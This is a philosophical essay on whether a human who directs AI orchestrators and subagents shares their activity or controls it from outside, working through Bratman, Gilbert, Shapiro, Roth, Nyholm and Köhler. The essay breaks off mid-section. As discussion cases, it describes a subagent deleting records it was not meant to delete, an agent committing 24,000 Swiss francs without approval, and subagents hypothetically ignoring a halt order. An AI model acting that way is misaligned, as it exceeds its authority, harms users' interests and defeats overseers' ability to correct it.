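# Human Supervisors Directing AI Subagents: Participants in a Joint Activity or External Controllers

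## What it means to direct AI subagents, and what counts as acting together

Directing AI subagents means giving a goal to an AI system that breaks the work into tasks and hands them to other AI agents. The person who gives the goal can usually check, correct or stop the work, but the agents carry it out. Philosophers of action have spent decades asking what distinguishes people doing something together from people merely acting side by side. Their answers bear on whether someone who directs AI agents takes part in what the agents do or only controls it from outside.

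Suppose Dana, an engineer, tells an AI system to move a shop's customer records to a new database overnight. The system divides the job among six other agents, and one of them deletes records the shop needed to keep. Dana wrote the instruction but carried out none of the tasks.

Dana is the supervisor, the human who sets the goal and terms of the work and may check, correct or stop it, but does not carry out its tasks. She instructs an orchestrator, an AI agent that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to other agents and combines their results. Each of the six other agents is a subagent, an AI agent that carries out a task assigned by an orchestrator or a supervisor. "Agent" is used here as engineers use it, to mean software that pursues a goal through a series of steps. It does not imply that the software has intentions in the sense that philosophers discuss, so the term alone does not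 settle whether Dana and the agents do anything together.

### Acting together and acting side by side

A joint activity is something two or more agents do together, rather than side by side. The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference with an example quoted in Ludwig (2007), *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. People in a park run to the same shelter when it starts to rain, and each would have run whatever the others did. In a second case, the same people are dancers in an outdoor ballet, and the choreographer has them converge on the same spot. Only the dancers are doing something together, though an onlooker might see no difference between the two cases.

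Ludwig points out that "we sang the national anthem" can mean either that each of us sang it, perhaps on different days, or that we sang it jointly. If Dana tells the shop's owner in the morning that "we moved the records", the dispute is over whether the joint reading is true.

Coordination is not enough for joint activity either, even when everyone knows about it. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two friends walking together down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside. All three keep a similar pace and avoid collisions, each doing what seems best to him given what the others are doing, and all of this is in the open. But the stranger might be hoping for a chance to get in the friends' way. He expects them to keep walking and plans around it, without intending that they do. Six subagents that avoid writing to the same table at the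 same moment would show the same kind of coordination as the stranger.

Most theorists therefore look for the difference in what the participants intend. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* notes that many polluters can cause severe environmental damage that none of them intends under any description, and that some philosophers want to count even this as something they do jointly. Whether those philosophers are right is an open question, and it matters for Dana's case. Dana intended the records to be moved, but the deletion was an unwanted by-product. A theory built on intentions applies most directly to the move, so the deletion needs separate treatment even if the move was joint.

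### Bratman's conditions, applied to a dinner

Most of this debate starts from an account by Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford. He first asks what a shared intention is for, and answers that it coordinates the participants' actions and planning and gives them a framework for bargaining when they disagree. He then tries to build something that serves these functions out of individuals' ordinary intentions, without supposing that a group has a mind of its own.

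Bratman bases his account of acting together on his theory of individual planning. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives the example of a plan to visit a sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial, since it leaves open how to get from the airport to her house. It still creates pressure to work out the means in time, rules out buying a ticket to Paris instead, and tends to stay settled without new information. A mere wish to see Boston would do none of this. Bratman proposes that the same pressures, applied to intentions with the right social content, produce the organisation we see when people act together.

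Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, sets out the resulting conditions. Let J stand for any activity. You and I share an intention to J when:

1. I intend that we J, and you intend that we J.
2. Each of us intends that we J because of both our intentions, and through subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between us.

Subplans are the detailed plans each person makes for carrying out the larger plan, and they mesh when they can all be carried out together. Shapiro works through the conditions using a couple cooking dinner, whom we can call Priya and Tom.

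The first condition concerns the whole dinner. Suppose Priya intended only to make a side dish and Tom intended only to bake a cake. Each would be doing a part, but neither would be under any pressure to make sure someone cooked the main course. If each intends that they cook dinner, a missing main course is a problem for both.

The philosopher David Velleman pressed a puzzle that this condition raises. To intend something is to settle that it will happen. If Priya can settle that she and Tom will cook, Tom seems to have no say, but if she cannot, it is hard to see how she can intend it. Bratman answers that each person's intention persists only as long as the other's does. Each can then be confident that if they keep to the plan, the other will too, which gives each enough control to intend the dinner without deciding for the other. He adds in passing that in special asymmetric cases, one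 person can intend another's action because they control how the other acts. This remark seems to fit Dana better than it fits the cooks. It would explain how she can intend that the records move, but the more completely she settles what the agents do, the harder it is to say that she shares the activity with them.

The second condition has two parts. The first is that the intentions interlock, meaning Priya intends that they cook partly by way of Tom's intention that they cook. Without this, she could satisfy her intention by taking hold of his hands and using them to chop the vegetables and stir the wok. Dinner would get made, but Tom would not have cooked with her. Bratman gives a similar example in which two people each intend that they "go for a walk" and each plan to bring it about by twisting the other's arm.

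The other part is the mesh between the participants' plans. Tom wants to deglaze the pan with water and Priya wants to use wine. While he is looking away, she replaces the water in his measuring cup with wine, and he pours it in. Tom acts intentionally and his intention contributes to the dinner, but the dinner comes about in a way he did not plan and would have objected to. Cooks who share an intention have to be willing to sort out such conflicts, by discussion or bargaining if necessary. They can want the dinner for different reasons, and their attempt to resolve a conflict may still fail if neither will accept the other's plan.

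Philosophers disagree about how closely participants' plans must mesh for them to act together. In *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, Ludwig describes Sue and Jake, who agree to paint half a house each, starting on opposite sides. Because of a misunderstanding, Jake starts in the wrong place, but each paints until reaching the other's work, and the house gets painted. Their detailed plans did not mesh, yet it would be odd to deny that they painted the house together. If Ludwig is right, one failure of plans to mesh during a night's work, even a serious one, does not by itself show that the work was not joint.

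The third condition, common knowledge, requires that it be out in the open between Priya and Tom that each intends that they cook together, not just that each happens to know it. Ludwig gives a case in which something like this is missing. Four neighbours practise the national anthem at six each evening with their windows open. Each knows what the other three will sing, but does not know that they know the same about him. Each intends that all four sing it together, and plans to achieve this by joining in. They do not sing together intentionally, even though they sing at the same time and each wanted that, because nobody's plan includes the others taking part knowingly.

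These conditions give a shared intention. For a shared activity, the intention must also lead to the result through mutual responsiveness, which Shapiro divides into responsiveness in planning and in action. Priya is responsive in planning when she decides to buy the vegetables after learning that Tom won't, and in action when she turns down the heat under the rice after seeing that his sauce is running late. Bratman calls cooperation without responsiveness in action "prepackaged cooperation". For example, two singers could plan a duet together but perform it by watching the clock, each coming in at the appointed second without listening to the other. On Bratman's account, their singing would not be a shared activity.

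Dana's night may look much like the duet sung by the clock. If she writes an instruction in the evening and reads a report in the morning, she adjusts to nothing the agents do in between. If she answers the orchestrator's questions at midnight and changes the plan in response, she and the orchestrator are at least somewhat responsive to each other. But responsiveness may not always be essential. Ludwig mentions saboteurs who agree not to contact one another during a mission, to lower the risk of discovery. They still seem to act together.

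Shapiro states the conditions as an exact definition, true of shared intentions and of nothing else. Bratman offers his only as sufficient. People act together where his conditions hold and work properly, but they might also do so under other arrangements. Ludwig goes further and asks whether the interlocking intentions would be enough on their own, with common knowledge and interdependence serving mainly to keep them stable. Meeting Bratman's conditions would therefore be strong evidence that Dana and the agents were acting jointly, though they might still be doing so if one condition failed. A critic who denied this would have to explain why the missing condition matters in this kind of case.

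### How Gilbert and Searle differ

Margaret Gilbert thinks that Bratman leaves out what people who act together owe one another. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022), José and Marta are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta is in a position to demand that he go on and to rebuke him for stopping, while a bystander is not obviously in that position. José also can't just announce that he is going home. Unless they have some special understanding, he needs Marta's agreement to leave without fault.

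Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. The parties openly express their readiness to commit together to a goal, and each then owes it to the others to act accordingly. Together, they must act roughly as a single person with that goal would. Their private aims can be quite different from the goal. José and Marta could both secretly hope to abandon the walk and still be walking to the bank together.

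Bratman agrees that such obligations are common but denies that joint activity requires them, since two admirers of Ayn Rand could sing a duet after telling each other "no obligations". Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, finds that Bratman's and Gilbert's theories require much the same of participants, including persistence, flexibility and a disposition to help. But a party to Bratman's kind of shared intention can end it by dropping her own part, whereas Gilbert's joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to give it up. On Gilbert's account, if Dana were acting together with the agents, she would need their concurrence to cancel the job at midnight, unless everyone understood from the start that she could stop it whenever she liked.

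Searle disagrees about the intentions themselves. In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, an essay that first appeared in 1990, Searle (2010) holds that "we intend" is primitive and that no set of "I intend" statements adds up to it. He also holds that these we-intentions exist only in the minds of individuals, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, a person can have one while being wrong about everyone else. Someone who leans on a stalled car may sincerely think "we are pushing the car" when the man beside him is only stretching his calves. He has the we-intention, but nobody is pushing the car with him. Similarly, Dana could sincerely think of the agents as colleagues, but that would not make them colleagues.

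### Why directed work needs a further argument

Unlike in Dana's case, no one is in charge among the cooks, the walkers or the singers. Bratman chose such cases deliberately, because his subject is what he calls modest sociality, small-scale shared activity without asymmetric authority. He includes two people singing a duet, taking a trip to New York together or having a conversation, but sets aside an orchestra with a conductor, a school trip led by a teacher and a conversation in which a language teacher guides a beginner. Smith notes that Bratman's 2014 book keeps this restriction and also leaves out groups within legal institutions and groups whose members change. That last exclusion could matter too, if an orchestrator replaces a subagent partway through a job.

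Bratman builds his theory for the simpler case first, and he does not argue that a conductor is outside the performance. But we can't apply his conditions for cooking dinner directly to Dana, because she can give the orchestrator instructions and it has no comparable power over her. When their plans conflict, the orchestrator's would probably give way. A defender of joint activity has to show that the conditions still hold when one side has this authority. Shapiro believes they do, with some adjustment.

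Roth (2023), reviewing Bratman's later book on institutions, explains that Bratman does not treat a large organisation as a single shared activity. Some people at its core share an intention to uphold its rules, while others on the periphery follow the same rules because it is convenient or prudent, without sharing the intention. Work can therefore be well organised, and directed from a single point, without everyone in it acting together. A further difficulty, unrelated to authority, is that every theory described so far was made for human beings. Bratman says plainly that not all agents are planning agents of the kind his theory needs, and whether AI subagents are is a separate question.

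### Participant, sole agent or outside planner

There are three main views of what Dana did that night. According to the participant view, supervising is a way of taking part in the joint activity. On this view, Dana and the agents moved the records together, and her part was to set the goal and terms and keep the power to step in. People who think a conductor performs the symphony along with the players will find this natural, although a conductor is at least present and responding to the players throughout.

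According to the instrument view, Dana acted alone and used the AI agents as tools. Her case resembles that of the cook who chops vegetables with someone else's hands, but if the agents have no intentions of their own, Dana has not bypassed anyone's will. When she says "we moved the records", she would be speaking loosely, as a sailor might say "we" of herself and her boat.

According to the outside-planner view, the agents did act together, but they followed a plan made by someone who was not a participant. The choreographer in Searle's ballet is such a planner, having decided that the dancers would converge without needing to dance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a more formal example, a sergeant at arms who is not a member of an assembly but must convene a meeting before it can act. The sergeant makes the assembly's action possible, but the action is still the assembly's.

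The phrase "external controller" can mean either of the last two positions, which are easy to confuse. Both deny that Dana was a participant, but they disagree about whether there was any joint activity. Evidence that the six subagents cooperated, for instance by adjusting their plans to one another in pursuit of a common goal, would support the claim that she planned their activity from outside and count against the claim that she merely used tools. Evidence that they have nothing like intentions would do the opposite. There may also be no single answer that fits every supervisor, since someone who types one line and goes to bed has a different relation to the work from someone who follows it through the night.

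A supervisor's accountability might depend on which role she has. A participant may have to answer for what the group did, someone who used the agents as instruments answers for her own act, and someone who planned from outside may answer mainly for the plan. Oversight might also depend on her role. Taking part seems to require following the agents' work and responding to it as it happens, while an outside planner could do most of her part before the work begins.

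## The case that a supervisor takes part in the activity

The fullest defence of the participant view comes from a debate about self-driving cars. In 2016 one of Google's cars hit a bus in California, and a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck that its sensors had not detected, killing the man in the car. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that such machines are agents, but that they collaborate with the people who direct them rather than acting independently. He was responding to several ethicists who thought the machines did act independently, and who worried that it would be unfair to hold any human responsible for the harm they did. Nyholm was writing about cars and military robots, but his reasoning applies equally well to an orchestrator that moves records overnight.

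### Nyholm's ladder of agency

Nyholm classifies agents by the functions they can perform, and sets aside the question of what they intend. This makes his account easier to apply to machines than Bratman's, though it also means he can call something an agent without showing that it could meet Bratman's conditions. He describes four kinds of agency, each more demanding than the one before:

1. Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings. The philosopher Philip Pettit's example is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
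2. Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules that allow some ways of reaching it and forbid others, as a player does who tries to score without committing a foul.
3. Supervised agency, which Nyholm also calls deferential, is pursuing a goal under rules while an authority watches who can stop the agent or take over. Players have this kind of agency when a referee is on the field.
4. Responsible agency is pursuing a goal under rules while being able to understand criticism of what one is doing, and to answer it by defending one's conduct or changing it.

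Agents of the last kind are more equal to their critics. They can hold their position by appealing to principles they think others should accept, whereas a merely supervised agent gives way when the authority intervenes. They and their critics owe one another justifications, so neither can simply give the other orders.

An automated car navigates, follows traffic rules and defers to someone, either the driver or the engineers who monitor it and update its software. It therefore has the first three kinds of agency, at least in traffic. It lacks responsible agency because it cannot discuss the reasons for its actions or take responsibility for them. Nyholm thinks a small child is in much the same position, though a child can do far more kinds of things.

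Dana's orchestrator seems to belong in the same category as the car. It pursues the goal of moving the records, works within the limits she set, and stops if she tells it to. But a language-based AI system can also produce a fluent defence of its choices when someone challenges them, which no car could do in 2017. This makes it less clear that the orchestrator falls short of responsible agency than it was for the car. The answer depends on whether producing a defence amounts to answering for what one did.

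### From another party's goal to a collaboration

Supervision alone does not make an action collaborative, as Nyholm shows with two examples. In the first, a child plays with its toys because it wants to, while a parent keeps an eye on it. The child is playing on its own. In the second, a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure the child does it the way the parent wants. Nyholm counts the raking as collaborative, even if the child does most of the work. The parent has the same power to intervene in both cases, but the raking serves the parent's goal.

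Nyholm reasons about the car in the same way. The traveller, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers decide how safely the car must drive and which rules it must follow. Someone with authority watches how the car performs and would stop it or take over if unhappy with the result. Because the car serves other people's goals under their authority, Nyholm concludes that it acts in collaboration with them. He holds that it cannot act independently, though even a small child can.

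Nyholm uses the example of a bank robbery to illustrate who is responsible for this sort of collaboration. An adult initiates the robbery and carries it out with a child. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. Nyholm takes it as clear that they rob the bank together and that the adult is the one to hold responsible. If so, someone can be a participant despite doing little of the labour and having a very different standing from the other participant. By this reasoning, the fact that Dana did none of the work on the database does not count against her having taken part.

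The example is less decisive than it looks, because the adult is at the scene and ready to act. If he had instead given the child a gun and a note the night before and gone to bed, we would blame him just as much, but it would be less natural to say that they robbed the bank together. So our readiness to blame him doesn't show that he took part.

Nyholm also requires very little supervision in some of his cases. In one, officers give a military robot its goals and will stop using it if it does not serve those goals. They could make that decision after the mission. By this standard, Dana was supervising while she slept, since she would read the report in the morning and could stop using the system if she disliked what she found.

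The same looseness brings in more participants. Nyholm says that if a car company monitors and updates the cars it has sold, a car collaborates with both its owner, who sets the end, and the company, which determines the means. By the same reasoning, the company that built Dana's system and keeps updating it would have taken part in moving the shop's records. Nyholm offers a list of questions for working out which human is most responsible in such cases. But he holds that a machine people can no longer stop or correct is not collaborating with them. On his account, if the subagents had ignored an order to halt, Dana could not have claimed to be acting with them from that point on.

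Nyholm does not explain why authority should join two agents in one activity. An order might seem to separate them, since one decides and the other obeys. Nyholm says he is relying on hierarchical models of collaboration but does not set one out, whereas Shapiro does.

### How a captain can sail with her crew

Shapiro admits that orders and shared activity often go badly together. If one of two people cooking dinner together started ordering the other around, they would probably no longer be cooking together. But he describes friends who plan to sail from New York to Nova Scotia and have reason to want someone in charge. On an earlier trip, they were all in danger because they could not coordinate during storms. They also lost time because nobody cared much whether they stopped in Maine, so nobody decided. This time they make one of the group captain. Shapiro thinks that if the first voyage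 was a shared activity, appointing a captain can hardly have stopped the second from being one too.

However, the captain does seem to break two of Bratman's conditions. Only the crew must adjust their plans to fit, so she does not seem committed to making their plans mesh. The crew must also respond to her without her having to respond to them.

Shapiro answers that the captain cares a lot about whether plans mesh. If she intends to dock in Maine, she risks disaster unless the crew intend to dock there too. If she wants to rig the sail herself, she has to find out whether anyone else is about to do it. Like any of the friends, she can deal with a conflict by changing her own plan or bargaining, but she can also give an order. When she orders the crew to head for Maine, she intends them to adopt that plan and change any other plans that conflict with it. An order is therefore another way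 to make plans mesh, and usually a quicker one.

This explains how an order differs from a trick. When Priya secretly swapped Tom's water for wine, she got the sauce she wanted without changing his plan. If she had been in charge of the kitchen and told him to use wine, she would have got the same sauce through Tom's own planning, because he would have changed his plan and poured the wine knowingly.

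Shapiro builds his definition of authority on this idea. Where J is the activity, A has J-authority over S when:

1. A intends that S take up what A orders as subplans of S's own, and revise any other subplans that do not fit.
2. S intends to take up A's orders in this way, and to revise the other subplans.
3. Both of these facts are common knowledge between them.

These conditions create a rational demand on the follower but don't give anyone a right to be obeyed, which is why Shapiro speaks of "J-authority". A gang of bank robbers can have a leader who meets all three, yet nobody has good reason to help the gang. The demand comes from S's intention to defer. Ignoring an order would go against that intention, and S can't reasonably drop it without a good enough reason to reconsider. This holds even if S was foolish to defer in the first place because the captain is, in Shapiro's word, a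 "nitwit". Deferring is sensible when the other person knows more, or when working everything out jointly would take too much effort.

Under Gilbert's theory, Dana can cancel the job on her own only if a prior understanding allows it. The definition also supplies that understanding, because an agent that has already settled on following her orders has settled on following an order to stop.

Shapiro argues that a good captain responds to her crew constantly, since she has to know what they plan and notice when something is going wrong so that she can compensate. But the crew may take their cues from her instead of from each other, and detailed orders may leave them no discretion, so that parts of the voyage resemble the duet sung by the clock. Shapiro therefore drops the requirement of mutual responsiveness in action but keeps the commitment to plans that mesh. On his account, subagents that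 take their timing from an orchestrator and ignore each other could still be acting together.

All this shows that someone in charge can be a participant, not that they must be. Shapiro's formal account of shared activity with authority first requires that the activity be shared, then adds authority. The friends in his example wanted to reach Nova Scotia together before anyone was captain, and the captain is on the boat with them. Dana shared no earlier project with her agents, and they did not choose her. Shapiro's later example of two hired painters, who follow a house owner's orders without caring whether the house gets painted, suggests that authority can organise people who share no intention.

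*Collective Intentional Activities*, a chapter on Shapiro's model, argues more generally that Shapiro's and Bratman's accounts are both circular because they explain collective action by using the notion of collective action. Bratman replies, and Shapiro repeats, that "we cook dinner" has a neutral reading that is true whether or not we cook cooperatively, and that the intentions in the theory use only this reading. If that works, the basic account is not circular. But J-authority would still not be a test of whether Dana was acting with the agents, because its definition assumes an activity in which she and they already have a place.

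### Acting on someone else's intention

The philosopher Abraham Roth offers a closer link between the person who decides and the person who acts. Suppose you intend that I do some shopping, and I go. On the view that Roth (2004) calls individualism in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, I can act on your intention only by making the decision again for myself. I would consider what you told me, but the intention I acted on would be mine alone.

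Roth thinks this misdescribes much of what people do together, and he begins his case with decisions a person makes alone. If I decided yesterday to go for a bike ride today, I don't normally reopen the question. I just go, because the earlier decision has settled it. Roth's thesis, which he calls Practical Intimacy, is that one person's intention can settle things for another in a similar way. You have to tell me what you intend for me to do, and I then take up the intention and act on it without deciding again. I now have the intention too, but I have it because you formed it. If I fail to act on it, I let you down, which Roth thinks helps to explain why people who act together are answerable to one another in a way that bystanders are not.

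*Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (Roth 2014) bears on the worry that the more completely Dana settles what the agents do, the less she shares the activity with them. Roth imagines that it is your birthday and I let you choose where we eat. You choose an Indian restaurant, and we go. You have decided what I will do, yet we are plainly going to dinner together. Roth finds two differences between your authority and that of a master whose every word the other must obey. First, I can revise or reject your decision if I learn something that undermines it, for example that the restaurant is closed or that you ignored my interests when you chose. Second, I can also have authority over you, because in carrying out your plan I may choose means that settle some things for you.

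Dana's night could have both features. If the orchestrator found that the new database was refusing connections, it might pause the move despite her instruction. If the orchestrator scheduled the final switch for three in the morning, Dana would have to plan around that. She would still have far more authority than the orchestrator, but not the kind that Roth thinks rules out sharing.

Roth also requires the follower to do more than comply. He describes driving to a conference in a strange city with a guide who knows the way. When the guide says to turn left, the driver turns without having worked out the route, but according to Roth he does so for the guide's reasons, which are to reach one street in order to get to another that leads downtown. One sign of this is that he will question an instruction that seems to defeat its purpose, such as a turn that takes them east when the guide had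 said that downtown was south. A driver who cared only about complying would not ask. Roth says that such a person would just be doing the guide's bidding, and would not contribute enough for the two of them to share the activity.

This suggests checking whether an AI agent responds to the point of an instruction or only to its wording. Suppose Dana's instruction was to clear out old records before the move, and the shop needed some of them. An agent that understood the point would have stopped to ask about those records instead of deleting them. Human employees often know the point of an instruction without anyone stating it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they absorb it through professional training and conversation, and that a manager can ask whether they see why a task matters. For an AI agent, it argues, someone has to spell out the reasons in advance,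 in a form the agent can track. If a supervisor writes down only the task, the agent may be able to do no more than follow her orders.

Roth is less sure where the authority to settle another person's actions comes from. It might come from consent, but consenting to take orders doesn't make the orders good, so the follower would also need some reason to think the other person competent. And when a stranger at the scene of an accident tells someone to call an ambulance, there seems to be no time for consent. Alternatively, Roth suggests, people have this authority because they are social creatures who routinely take up one another's intentions. Neither explanation applies easily to Dana's agents, which follow instructions because developers built them to.

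Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, extends Roth's idea to orders and requests in general, which he calls directives. He thinks that someone who issues a directive usually communicates an intention for the other person, who normally adopts it without independent deliberation. Most philosophers have instead assumed that a directive works by giving its recipient a reason. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's version, it gives a reason to do the thing and a further reason not to act on certain competing considerations.

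His main example closely resembles Dana's situation. A colleague phones and asks Story to find a document in their shared office. She tells him to try the filing cabinet, then the bookshelf, then her desk, where he finds it. She never enters the room, but Story says that they search for the document jointly, since she deliberates and directs while he looks. If he is right, someone can take part from a distance without doing any of the physical work. But the colleague is on the phone throughout, and chooses each new place after hearing that the document wasn't in the last one.

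Story also notices that a director has a more immediate reason to intervene in work she has ordered than a bystander does. A passer-by who thinks a speaker is hurting his own cause still has to ask whether it is her business to interrupt, but a union president who sent the speaker has reason to stop him as soon as she judges that the speech is backfiring. Dana would be in the president's position if she woke at midnight and saw an agent about to delete the wrong table. This is good evidence that the work is in some sense hers, but weaker evidence that she shares it, since a driver has just as immediate a reason to correct a car that drifts out of its lane. Story himself says that a person who complies with a directive functions as an extension of the director's agency, and a defender of the instrument view could borrow that phrase.

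His account of young children gives the participant view more distinctive support. Psychologists find that children act jointly with others before they have a developed understanding of other minds, so young children can hardly meet conditions that require each participant to grasp what the others intend and know. Story suggests that a child can act jointly by adopting the intentions that a more competent partner communicates, while the partner structures the interaction. If that is enough for the child raking leaves, an AI agent would not need a detailed understanding of Dana's mind to act with her, though it would still need to be able to adopt an intention.

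### Whether the view makes too many people participants

If setting a goal and keeping watch were enough to make someone a participant, the participant view would cover too many cases. A thermostat responds to the room to reach a temperature its owner chose, and the owner can check it and switch it off. A thermostat programmed never to heat an empty house even follows a rule. By Nyholm's tests, the owner and the thermostat would be heating the house together.

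An exam poses a different problem for this case because both parties are people. A teacher gives a pupil a question he did not choose, watches him work on it and can stop him if he breaks the rules. But she is not answering the question with him, and it would be cheating if she did.

Story describes a chief executive who orders a press officer to announce that profits are rising when they are falling. The press officer makes the announcement. Story holds the executive responsible for it, and thinks it is in a sense her announcement too. But he supposes that she never checks whether the order was carried out, or even thinks of it again, and he denies that issuing it was enough of a contribution to make the announcement joint. He then imagines that she dies of a heart attack just after sending the order. She is dead by the time of the announcement, so it would be odd to say that she and the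 press officer are making it together.

A defender can answer these cases by adding conditions from Shapiro and Roth to Nyholm's argument. The thermostat has no plans of its own to revise in response to an order, so its owner lacks J-authority over it. The teacher intends the pupil to produce the answer without her. The executive stops responding to events once she has given the order, whereas a captain keeps adjusting her plans and orders in response to how the voyage is going. On this stricter version, a supervisor takes part when she intends her direction and the agents' work to produce the result together, the agents adopt her instructions as plans, and she keeps responding to how the work goes.

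Some employers will still count as participants, which seems right. One of Story's examples is the owner of a lawn-mowing business who decides which lawn her employees will mow today and which tomorrow. If a mower breaks and she rearranges the week, it seems reasonable to say that she and her employees got the lawns mowed together. A shareholder who only collects the profits has no such role.

A supervisor can be responsive without staying awake. A captain who goes below to sleep, leaving orders to wake her if the wind rises, is still sailing the boat with her crew. Dana could similarly tell the orchestrator to pause and ask her before it deleted anything. This is called escalation, where an agent stops and refers a decision to a human under conditions set in advance. If Dana then went to bed with her phone beside her, she would resemble the captain. The participant view would be much less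 plausible if she typed one line and gave it no more thought until morning, because she would then be closer to the executive.

People who use AI systems seem to distinguish handing over work from withdrawing from it. In the user study *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), participants judged separately how much of a task an AI system should carry out and how closely they themselves should stay involved. One thing they valued was taking part in the activity for its own sake. Their preferences count against assuming that someone who delegates the execution has also given up any part in the activity, though they can't settle whether a supervisor is acting with the agents.

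A supervisor may also take part in some stages of a job but not others. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026), which proposes how courts should assign liability, discusses a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao classes jobs like this as joint planning, in which the human controls what is to be done and the agent controls how. But he thinks the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan they shared or something the agent chose without asking the man to approve it. When an agent changes its intermediate goals without checking, Yao calls this autonomous drift and says that none of the elements of shared activity is present. Similarly, the move on Dana's night could have been a joint activity that did not include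 the deletion.

The stricter version of the participant view rules out the thermostat because it cannot adopt a plan, so the view depends on AI agents being able to adopt one. Nyholm did not need this assumption, because he could call a car a collaborator based on what it does, without asking what it intends. Critics challenge the assumption most strongly, arguing that a machine can be supervised without having the capacities that collaboration requires. Yao uses Bratman's conditions only as a diagnostic tool. He denies that current AI systems form shared intentions or have real commitments, and thinks that they produce a "functional illusion" of cooperation, which leads people to check less than they should.

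## The case that a supervisor uses AI agents as instruments

The most developed case for the instrument view is Köhler's reply to Nyholm. In *Responsible AI?*, Köhler (2020) argues that people who set tasks for autonomous machines use them as instruments, much as someone uses a trained dog, and are therefore responsible for the results. In his longer reply, he accepts that such machines are agents with supervised agency and that the humans who direct them are the ones to hold responsible when the machines do harm, and he denies only that the humans and machines act together.

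### Supervision without collaboration

Köhler can grant that the machines are agents because he assumes functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of the role it plays in a system. On this theory, the belief that there is beer in the fridge is a state that usually results from seeing the beer there and leads a person who wants a beer to go to the fridge. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, has states that track the position on the board and a state that directs it toward winning, and it chooses its moves accordingly. Köhler thinks this is enough to make it an agent.

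Köhler's view therefore differs from one that treats software like a hammer. Evidence that Dana's subagents have goals would not refute his view, because it treats them as minimal agents, which can pursue goals but cannot be responsible for what they do. He puts animals and children in this group, and he assumes without argument that current AI belongs there too.

Köhler then asks whether a minimal agent could act together with a person under any of the leading theories. In Gilbert's theory, people who act together are obligated to one another to do their parts. Köhler argues that only an agent capable of moral responsibility can have such obligations, which excludes current machines. Gilbert says the obligations are not moral, but Köhler replies that they are similar enough to moral obligations, since anyone who breaks one can be criticized in much the same way.

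Searle's theory also excludes machines, but on the grounds that we-intentions are a basic feature of living creatures. Dropping the biological requirement would not help Nyholm much, because if a we-intention isn't made up of anything simpler, it is hard to see how anyone could check whether a machine has one.

The argument from Gilbert may rule out too much. If children cannot be responsible agents, the argument implies that a three-year-old can't build a tower of blocks with her father. Story's account of young children was meant to allow for cases like this. Anyone sure that the two are building the tower together has reason to doubt Gilbert's theory, or Köhler's reading of it, before drawing any conclusion about machines.

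Köhler thinks Bratman's theory gives Nyholm his best chance, since a minimal agent could in principle meet its conditions. The first condition is that each party intends that they do the thing together. Suppose a man tells a self-driving car to take him home, and watches the road so that he can take over if necessary. The car might intend to drive to his address, while he intends to use the car to get home. Neither intends that they drive home together, so the first condition fails, and so do the other two, which build on it. Yet the car has done everything the man wanted while he supervised it. Köhler concludes that supervising an agent is not enough to make the activity joint.

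The same description could fit Dana's case. The orchestrator might intend to move the records into the new database by morning, while Dana intends to use the orchestrator to move them.

Nyholm could object that he meant collaboration under someone's authority, which Bratman's theory leaves out. Köhler answers that Shapiro's account, which adds authority, still requires the activity to be shared. Putting the man in charge of the car settles whose plan prevails when their plans conflict, but it doesn't give either of them the intention that they drive home together. Shapiro ultimately prefers a weaker account, in which the participants only have to accept a shared plan, but a car can do its job without accepting one.

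### Dogs, horses and the people who use them

If the man and the car are not acting together, we need another reason to hold him responsible. Köhler bases this reason on the difference between choosing a goal and choosing the means. If Smith hires Jones to service his car and Jones doesn't do it, Jones is to blame when a fault goes unnoticed. Jones has what Köhler calls strong autonomy because he can choose his own objectives, and this can shift responsibility from Smith to him.

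A dog has only weak autonomy. Suppose Jackson orders a dog to destroy his neighbour's furniture and then just supervises. The dog decides how to tear into the sofa, but Jackson is responsible for the damage because he gave it the task. Köhler thinks autonomous machines are like the dog, because they work out how to do what strongly autonomous agents have told them to do.

People have long used animals this way and have developed norms for it. Those who breed and train police dogs must prepare them well enough for the job, make sure handlers can control them, warn buyers of the dangers and ensure that handlers are properly trained. Handlers must know the risks, protect bystanders and avoid treating a dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler applies similar norms to the designers and users of AI. In his view, these norms follow from general principles about using anything risky. If a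 dog and an unreliable machine each have a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander, he sees no moral difference between using the dog and using the machine.

He extends the account to Nyholm's bank robbery example, where he thinks the adult is responsible because the adult uses the child as an instrument. He admits that the child has its own goals and that the adult controls it less than a driver controls an automated car. He also points out that Nyholm's questions for finding the responsible human, such as who can stop the car and who is best placed to monitor it, are the same ones we would ask after an accident with a tool.

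That is true, but it also means the same people are usually to blame under both theories. For example, *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) applies Nyholm's approach to newer AI agents, and holds that what an AI system does is often something it does together with one or more humans. It concludes that developers as well as users can be responsible, since developers also design and supervise the agents. Köhler's norms for breeders and handlers apply to the same two groups. We therefore can't use our judgements about who should answer for the lost records to determine whether Dana and the agents acted together.

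Some philosophers would also resist the comparison because of how they view animals. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher John Sullins holds that a guide dog deserves moral praise of its own, alongside its breeder, trainer and user. If so, an animal can contribute more to an activity than an instrument does. But most of us would hesitate to blame a guide dog for leading its owner into traffic, and Köhler's argument depends more on that reluctance than on whether we praise the dog.

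### When no one can predict what the agent will do

A common objection is that people can't be responsible for behaviour they could not foresee. Köhler separates two situations that this might describe.

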